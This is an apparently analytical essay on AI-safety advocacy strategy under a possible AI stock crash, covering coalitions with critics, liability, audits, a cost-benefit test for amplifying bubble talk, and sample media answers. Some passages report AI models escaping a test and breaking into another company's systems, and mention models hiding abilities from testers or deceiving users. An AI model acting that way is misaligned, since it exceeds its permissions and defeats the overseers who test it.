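| Liability for harm | Parents, artists and consumer groups; many safety advocates | Not for ordinary harm, but yes for damages based on catastrophic risk |
| Independent audits | Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team; many AI ethicists | Not to require them, but yes to decide what to test first |
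| Limits on training | Mainly safety advocates | Yes, unless the limit is on energy use |
| International pause | PauseAI, Yudkowsky | Yes |

**Data-centre moratorium.** Residents object to electricity bills, water use and noise, Sanders worries about workers, and Yudkowsky wants to slow the race to superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI is useless has an especially good reason to oppose building more data centres for it. But under a moratorium, companies could still train a dangerous model in existing data centres or build new ones abroad. A national moratorium would also cut chip orders and construction so sharply that it might set off the crash described earlier, with the same harm to savers and electricians.

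**Liability.** Parents whose child was harmed by a chatbot can want the right to sue, whatever they think about AGI. In September 2025, senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems. Ordinary lawsuits do less to prevent catastrophes, because the damages could exceed what the company can pay and the people who would sue could be dead. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) therefore proposes extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

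Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. The extra damages for that risk would be about $100 million. A jury that thinks AI is weak might put the chance at 1 in a million, which would reduce the extra damages to $100,000. Safety advocates and critics who call AI overhyped could therefore support the same liability law and still disagree in court about how much it requires a defendant to pay.

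Independent audits are the most promising measure for an alliance, because some of the people who disagree most about AI's future have already endorsed them together. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the *AI 2027* team. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change. Both sides support transparency and independent audits, and both think AI should not control critical systems while researchers cannot reliably make it do what people intend. They also agree that governments should not let recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, happen unmonitored.

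Bender also wants rigorous testing before anyone uses these systems. She would test whether a product works as its seller claims, while a safety advocate would want to know whether a model can write computer viruses or hide its abilities from testers. An audit law can require both kinds of test, but inspectors have limited time and money.

Critics who think large models are harmful and wasteful might accept a cap on training, but they would probably define it by energy use, which leaves the loophole described earlier. Gebru's preference for systems with defined tasks is closer to what safety advocates want.

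Narayanan and Kapoor would oppose safety advocates on drastic measures based on the prospect of uncontrollable superintelligence. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that it can absorb accidents and attacks. According to the law journal site Jotwell, they oppose aggressive safety laws such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but not laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

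The two sides of the joint essay disagree about one prediction. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* team, says that AI will probably start improving itself within two to ten years and that this will overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations. Whether a cap on training is a sensible precaution or a harmful mistake depends on how likely that is.

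**International pause.** Governments will not give up a valuable technology, or let rivals inspect their data centres, to stop something they think is a marketing trick. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the *AI 2027* team imagines a verified agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 to give researchers a decade to make it safe. Every part of the plan depends on both governments believing that superintelligence is possible. *AI 2027* reached millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance. Advocates would risk losing such readers if they joined a campaign that calls AI a con.

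### What happened in past campaigns

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Gary Marcus, despite his doubts about language models. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of language models by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, all of whom rejected the letter.

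The critics whose research the AI pause letter cited agreed with parts of it. A statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* supports the letter's proposal for watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but says "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow such ideas. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

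The letter's backers and handling made matters worse. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that Elon Musk's foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, and that some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Xi Jinping. Axbom (2023) quotes the four researchers calling the institute longtermist, which they saw as a reason to distrust it. No leading laboratory paused, and the critics' support would probably not have changed that. But the quarrel gave journalists a second story, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas credit it with drawing wider attention to the tension between AI ethics and AI safety.

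The fight over state AI laws in 2025 went much better. The House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and the Senate's version would have withheld broadband money from states that regulated it. State attorneys general, Republican governors, child-safety campaigners, musicians and unions all objected, as did AI safety groups such as Encode. Amba Kak, West's co-director at AI Now, testified against the ban in the House. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

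Members of that coalition did not have to agree about how powerful AI is. Their victory let Tennessee keep its law protecting singers' voices and left California free to pass SB 53, its law on the most advanced models, three months later. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one, because allies do not have to agree on a text. The dispute continued in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

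In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, with a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Its signatories included Hinton, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The wording was more careful than in 2023. It referred to companies' stated goal of building superintelligence, which a sceptic can accept without thinking that they will succeed. Even so, the alliance mainly joined people from opposing parties who took the prospect of superintelligence seriously, a prospect that Bender, Gebru and Zitron reject. More than 100,000 people signed, but no government has adopted the ban.

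The 2026 campaigns have produced more votes than agreements. Sanders and Yudkowsky support the same moratorium, and in November voters overwhelmingly backed local versions of it. Most of those voters were thinking of their electricity bills or neighbourhoods, so safety advocates can claim little credit. The Center for AI Safety's coalition against Anthropic that month did not visibly hurt the company's flotation. Opponents already accuse AI safety of being a front for the "woke left", and each joint campaign with AI Now or Sanders gives them another example. That association would hurt policy insiders more than protest groups, because insiders need Republican votes.

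### When coalitions of opponents last

Threats seem to hold alliances like these together better than opportunities do. Suzanne Staggenborg (1986), in *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement*, found that American abortion-rights groups joined forces when they faced an urgent threat or an exceptional opportunity. When the urgency passed, they competed for members and money again, and their ideological differences began to matter again. Holly McCammon and Karen Campbell (2002), in *Allies on the Road to Victory*, studied the alliance between campaigners for women's votes and the temperance movement, and found that threats, such as political defeats, did more than opportunities to bring them together.

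The 99 to 1 vote fits this pattern, because every member of the coalition was about to lose laws it cared about. A friendlier Congress in January would be an opportunity, and by these findings opportunities hold coalitions together less well than threats do. The allies would also have to choose which bill to push first.

Nancy Whittier's *Frenemies* (2018) covers a more extreme case, the campaigns of feminists and conservatives against pornography and sexual violence in the United States. The two sides supported the same legislation on violence against women while describing the problem in different terms, and Congress passed the Violence Against Women Act in 1994. Feminists who opposed pornography mostly kept their distance from conservatives, but other feminists still condemned them as allies of the right. A safety advocate who shares a platform with Zitron could likewise be condemned for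 an alliance that hardly exists.

Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, compared the groups that organised the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. A coalition for a single event could manage with loose arrangements, while lasting ones needed committed money and staff, and rules for making decisions. Staggenborg found that coalitions caused less conflict when outside funding paid for their running costs, because member groups did not have to give up their own money. Ellen's proposal to fund outside groups without conditions could help in the same way, provided the donors did not expect a say in the message.

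Even a well-funded coalition would come under strain after it won. If a law required audits, a regulator would have to decide whether to first inspect hiring software that discriminates against Black applicants or a model that can hack into a bank, and the former allies would lobby on opposite sides.

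## How do amplifying, allying, preparing and staying neutral compare?

Advocates can combine some of the four options. A group could campaign with unions for an audit law, save money in case of a crash and still decline to say whether AI is a bubble. Amplifying rules out neutrality. It also makes preparation look suspicious, because a group that promotes talk of a bubble while it has draft bills ready for a crash seems to be trying to cause one.

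How well each option turns out depends on whether AI shares crash and whether AI systems keep improving.

### Four possible futures

McGeever (2026) reports in *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* that by 1 December the Philadelphia chip index was 45 per cent below its peak and Oracle's shares were down 70 per cent. If the rest of the sector fell as far and funding dried up, that would be a crash.

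Commentators tend to overestimate the risk of a crash, though. McGeever reports a study by academics at Cambridge and London Business School, who used language models to analyse 795,964 articles from 170 years of *The Economist*. On average the articles implied a 20 per cent chance of a major market collapse within six months, but collapses followed only about 5.7 per cent of the time. Unusually intense warnings had some predictive value, since the Nasdaq tended to do worse than the S&P 500 over the next one to two years. McGeever thinks the long slump after the dotcom crash probably skews that result.

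AI could keep improving for some time after a crash. Leicht argued in 2025 that investors had already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing, and that many researchers work on AI out of conviction. Praveen Agrawal of the lender OakNorth made a similar point about new limits on data centres in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026). He expects the capacity already under construction to keep model upgrades on track through 2028. His forecast probably wouldn't hold in a crash, which could leave some of those data centres half-built.

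AI progress could also continue outside the United States. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) warns that Chinese AI systems could become the standard across much of the world. American safety laws would then cover a smaller share of the AI that people use.

The table compares the options for an advocate who fears that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.

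| Option | Crash, progress continues | Crash, progress stalls | No crash, progress continues | No crash, progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify | Gains: credit for the forecast, weaker companies. Loses: public belief in a danger that is still growing | Gains: credit for the forecast, more time. Loses: goodwill, if savers blame the campaign | Gains: some new supporters. Loses: trust, when it needs people to listen | Gains: a reputation for seeing through hype. Loses: trust in its forecasts, as the crash never comes |
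| Ally | Gains: partners who can organise quickly. Loses: agreement on what to regulate, as partners say that AI never worked | Gains: partners with more influence. Loses: control of the agenda, which shifts to present harms | Gains: any law the allies pass together. Loses: trust, if people link it to claims that AI is weak | Gains: any law the allies pass together. Loses: support for limits on future models |
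| Prepare | Gains: money and draft laws when rivals have neither. Loses: little, except the cost of preparing | Gains: enough money to keep its staff. Loses: effort spent on laws that no longer seem urgent | Gains: drafts it can use after an accident. Loses: the use of money it kept in reserve | Gains: savings for a longer campaign. Loses: effort spent on unused drafts |
| Stay neutral | Gains: a warning that never depended on share prices. Loses: influence over the first new laws | Gains: no blame for the crash. Loses: income it had not protected | Gains: an intact reputation. Loses: almost nothing | Gains: no failed crash forecast. Loses: some of its audience to louder critics |

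Amplifying bubble talk works best if a crash comes and AI progress stalls, but success matters least in that scenario because the danger has receded. Advocates who expect dangerous AI soon should care most about the two scenarios in which progress continues. In both, amplifying damages the belief they most need the public to hold.

The worst result of preparing is wasted money and effort, though that could be serious for an organisation that expects a catastrophe within three years. Staying neutral has little downside unless there is a crash, in which case a neutral group that has not prepared may lose staff and find that other people have written the new laws.

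### When would amplifying be worth it?

Amplifying is worth doing only if

q(B − H) + R > C

q is how much the campaign raises the probability of a crash, B is the safety benefit of a crash, and H is the harm a crash does to other people. R is the benefit of the bubble story even without a crash, such as new supporters, and C is the loss of credibility from the campaign. All except q must be in the same unit.

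The figures in this example are invented, except for the world population of 8 billion and the value of $13 million per death prevented, both used earlier. Suppose a good safety law would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. It would save 8 million lives on average, worth about $104 trillion. Call that 100 million units, so one unit is about $1 million.

- **B is 10 million units.** The advocate thinks a crash is 55 per cent likely to cut the risk by as much as the law would, and 45 per cent likely to raise it by the same amount.
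- **H is 2 million units.** The crash costs workers and savers about $2 trillion.
- **q is 1 in 100,000.** An ordinary campaign is unlikely to move AI shares for more than a few days.
- **R is 400 units.** New supporters make the law more likely to pass by 4 in a million.
- **C is 1,000 units.** Lost credibility makes the law less likely to pass by 1 in 100,000.

The campaign gains (10 million − 2 million) ÷ 100,000 = 80 units from the chance of a crash. Adding 400 gives 480, which is less than 1,000, so the campaign fails the test. The next table uses different assumptions.

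| Change | q(B − H) | R | C | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 400 | 1,000 | No |
| q is ten times larger | 800 | 400 | 1,000 | Yes |
| The advocate is 90% sure that a crash lowers the risk | 780 | 400 | 1,000 | Yes |
| The advocate is only 45% sure | −120 | 400 | 1,000 | No |
| The story wins two and a half times as much support | 80 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| The campaign costs 60% less credibility | 80 | 400 | 400 | Yes |

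To break even with the other figures unchanged, either q would have to be 7.5 times larger or the advocate would have to be 81 per cent sure that a crash lowers the risk. The evidence about laws, cheap chips and surviving companies does not justify that much confidence.

If R is larger than C, the campaign can be worthwhile even though it has almost no effect on the market. This is most plausible for a protest group whose members have long believed that AI is a bubble, since it would win supporters without contradicting its earlier statements. C would be much larger for a policy group that depends on officials' trust.

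Doubling the harm to savers and workers would lower the campaign's value by only another 20 units, because preventing extinction counts for so much in the example. Someone who thinks it is worse to harm people deliberately than as a side effect should give H more weight. If H reached 10 million units, a crash would have no net benefit.

Passing the test shows only that amplifying is better than doing nothing. If q were ten times larger, the campaign would have a net benefit of 200 units, but the same staff could do better by lobbying for the law if that raised its chance of passing by even 3 in a million.

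### What if many groups acted together?

If a hundred groups campaigned and all the effects simply grew a hundredfold, the campaign would still fail, with 48,000 units on the left of the formula and 100,000 on the right. To pass, the groups together would need to influence the market by more than the sum of their separate efforts, perhaps by frightening lenders who were already nervous. For example, if they raised the probability of a crash by a full percentage point, ten times the sum of their separate effects, the total on the left would be 80,000 + 40,000 = 120,000, and the campaign would pass.

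It would also put much more at risk. Raising the chance of a $2 trillion loss by one percentage point costs other people $20 billion on average. If the true chance that a crash lowers the risk were 45 per cent rather than 55, the total would be −80,000, and the groups would have done great harm while believing they were helping. The groups most eager to start such a campaign would also tend to be the ones that had overestimated its benefits.

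The other terms probably wouldn't grow evenly either. The groups would reach many of the same people, so R would grow less than a hundredfold. C might grow more, because a coordinated campaign to frighten investors would look like the manipulation that critics already accuse advocates of.

Even famous people speaking together have had a limited effect. On the first trading day after Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slower pace of AI development in September, Nvidia fell 3.3 per cent and the Nasdaq only 0.5 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Because those men run companies that buy the chips and a hundred non-profits do not, one percentage point is a generous guess for the non-profits' effect.

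### How to prepare

Todd's advice to admit in advance that a crash is possible, and not to hype near-term progress, is easy to follow. He also suggests that advocates think about how they would respond if public opinion changed suddenly. A policy group could add a sentence to its briefings, such as "AI shares may fall sharply, but a fall would be little evidence about whether the next model is safe." If it gives odds, it could start from the 5.7 per cent that McGeever reports for any six-month period and explain why it thinks today's odds are higher.

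Financial reserves cost more. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year and gets 60 per cent of it from donors whose wealth is mostly in AI shares. If those donors halved their grants, the group would lose $600,000 a year. To avoid cuts for two years, it would need $1.2 million in reserve, or about seven months' spending. It should keep that money in cash or short-term government bonds, which a crash would be unlikely to hurt. A group that expects catastrophe soon may not want to leave the money unspent. It could ask donors to promise emergency help, but those with AI shares might be unable to keep that promise after a crash.

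Draft laws take the most work. Ellen told a commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that a crash alone would not stop AI companies. The movement he wants to fund would need something specific to ask for. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, warns in *After the AI Crash* (2026) that Congress will be in a hurry after a crash and will shelve any reform that takes time to design. He has therefore written a list of laws for Congress to start debating now.

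He would restrict circular deals and hidden debt, prosecute fraud, expand unemployment insurance and create a regulator for AI and digital markets. He also proposes an AI version of the Glass–Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* explains that companies would have to give up either their AI models or their data centres. This could matter for safety because companies that own both, such as Google, are among the best able to keep training models through a crash.

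Other items on the list could reverse any slowdown in AI that a crash had caused. Ramzanali wants to rescue useful technology by having the government turn failed data centres into a public cloud, which would sell computing to anyone who needed it, and fund AI research that companies had abandoned. Safety advocates could still support the public cloud if the law banned training runs above a certain size until independent testers had approved them. They would have to draft that condition before the plan became popular.

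Ramzanali opposes bailouts and says that if the government does help companies, the public should get something in return, such as shares. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* also calls for the government to rule out a rescue. It lists existing government support, including a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. Safety advocates have a reason to prefer conditions on testing and training to public shareholdings, because a government that owns part of an AI company gains when the company grows.

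Two bills in Congress show how different the responses to a crash and to an accident can be. On 11 June the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act, which would make a Treasury research office collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI (Senate Banking Committee announcement, 2026). In July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

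A crash would create demand for Warren's bill, which does nothing about dangerous models. To use a crash, advocates would have to persuade legislators to add safety provisions to a financial law. Planning for a crash does have some appeal in both parties, since Warren and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn took part in an event on Ramzanali's subject, according to Vanderbilt Law School.

The next opportunity to pass an AI law may not depend on a crash. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted that Congress would be most willing to pass one soon after the midterm elections, and that the chance would disappear once campaigning for the presidential primaries began, around late 2027. He advises advocates to build safety requirements into measures on issues that already worry voters, because legislators tend to drop a separate safety section when negotiations get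 difficult. For example, a child-safety law could require developers to test whether models deceive or flatter users, which more powerful systems also do.

The same method would suit a crash. If voters were angry about lost pensions, advocates could propose that AI companies pass independent safety tests before receiving public money. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more ambitious idea called premarket approval, in which developers would have to design each model for specified uses and independent auditors would check the safety tests before release. Premarket approval would not cover models used only within a company, so a draft would need to apply the same rule before internal use.

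### What staying neutral involves

Before a crash, staying neutral means not forecasting share prices and not citing investment figures as proof that AI is powerful. After a crash, Leicht would have advocates do nothing. He suggests that those whose reputations depended on bold claims about progress and investment should "go into hiding a little bit" and return when the conversation resumes. Each public appearance would remind people of their old claims, and explaining that they had technically been right would make it worse.

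This advice suits an advocate who spent years quoting investment figures, but not a whole movement. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act became law in July 2002, so an organisation that stayed quiet for a year after the bankruptcy would have missed the entire debate over the law. A group could instead choose a spokesperson whose argument never relied on the boom, such as a researcher who studied the Hugging Face attack.

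Leicht also thinks a small crash could help, because people might stop judging AI policy by how well AI products sell. Judging it that way hides some of the worst risks, such as those from models that companies use internally.

The strongest objection to neutrality is that if advocates don't answer the public's questions about the bubble, others will. Many people are likely to ask, since 73 per cent of Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by NDTV that technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society. The leaders of Nvidia and Dell have dismissed the worry by pointing to strong demand, according to the Los Angeles Times. By contrast, the former US labour secretary Robert Reich wrote in November that AI had been built on little more than "hope, hype, and hysteria" (Reich (2026), in *The Bubble Is Bursting*). Someone who heard only these answers might conclude that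 AI is either a sound investment or a fraud, and neither conclusion would prepare them for dangerous AI.

The objection is right about the danger but doesn't show that advocates should take a side on the bubble. They have no special knowledge of share prices, and central banks already warn savers. Advocates do know why a falling share price doesn't make an AI system safe. Few other people will explain this, and advocates can do so without forecasting a crash.

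Silence is wrong in two cases. An advocate who learns that an AI company is hiding large debts should tell regulators, whatever the effect on its shares. An advocate who has cited rising investment as evidence that AGI is near should give the public an explanation if investment collapses.

### Three answers to a journalist

A journalist who asks "Is AI a bubble?" will probably use one or two sentences of the reply. An advocate who chose to amplify might say:

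> "Yes. These companies have promised to spend far more money than they have, and they're gambling with your pension. When it collapses, we need to make sure they can never do this again."

An advocate allied with critics of AI hype might say:

> "A lot of what these companies tell you is sales talk. I expect AI to become much more powerful than some of my allies do, but we agree that companies shouldn't evaluate themselves, so we want independent audits."

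A neutral advocate might say:

> "I don't know, but a crash wouldn't make AI safe. In July, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into another company's systems, and that would be just as alarming if AI shares fell by half tomorrow."

The amplifying answer is the easiest to quote and the most likely to please an angry audience. But it would be embarrassing if there were no crash, and it doesn't address catastrophe. Even Reich was more careful, telling readers he was not suggesting they sell their shares. He also doubted that the market would bounce back on the Monday after he wrote, but US share indexes rebounded strongly that week.

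The allied answer directs attention to a law and can hold up whether the market crashes or recovers. But a journalist could easily cut its middle sentence, which would make the safety advocate seem to think that AI is mostly marketing. Some critics would dislike that sentence too. Scherer, writing for the LPE Project, urges policymakers to reject the industry's story outright by "calling bullshit on AI itself", which a safety advocate cannot honestly do.

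The neutral answer would still be true in all four futures. It resembles Altman's 2025 remark, recounted in Hashim's *Bubbles can still change the world*, that investors were overexcited but AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Unlike Altman, the neutral advocate takes no position on share prices and gives evidence of danger that listeners can check. "I don't know" may sound evasive, so the advocate should move quickly to that evidence. A group preparing for a crash can give the same answer and add that a crash is possible.

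The journalist may then ask whether the advocate wants a crash. A neutral advocate can say no and explain who would lose their savings or jobs. An allied advocate can say the same and return to discussing audits. An advocate amplifying the story to slow AI development would have to admit to the plan or lie about it.
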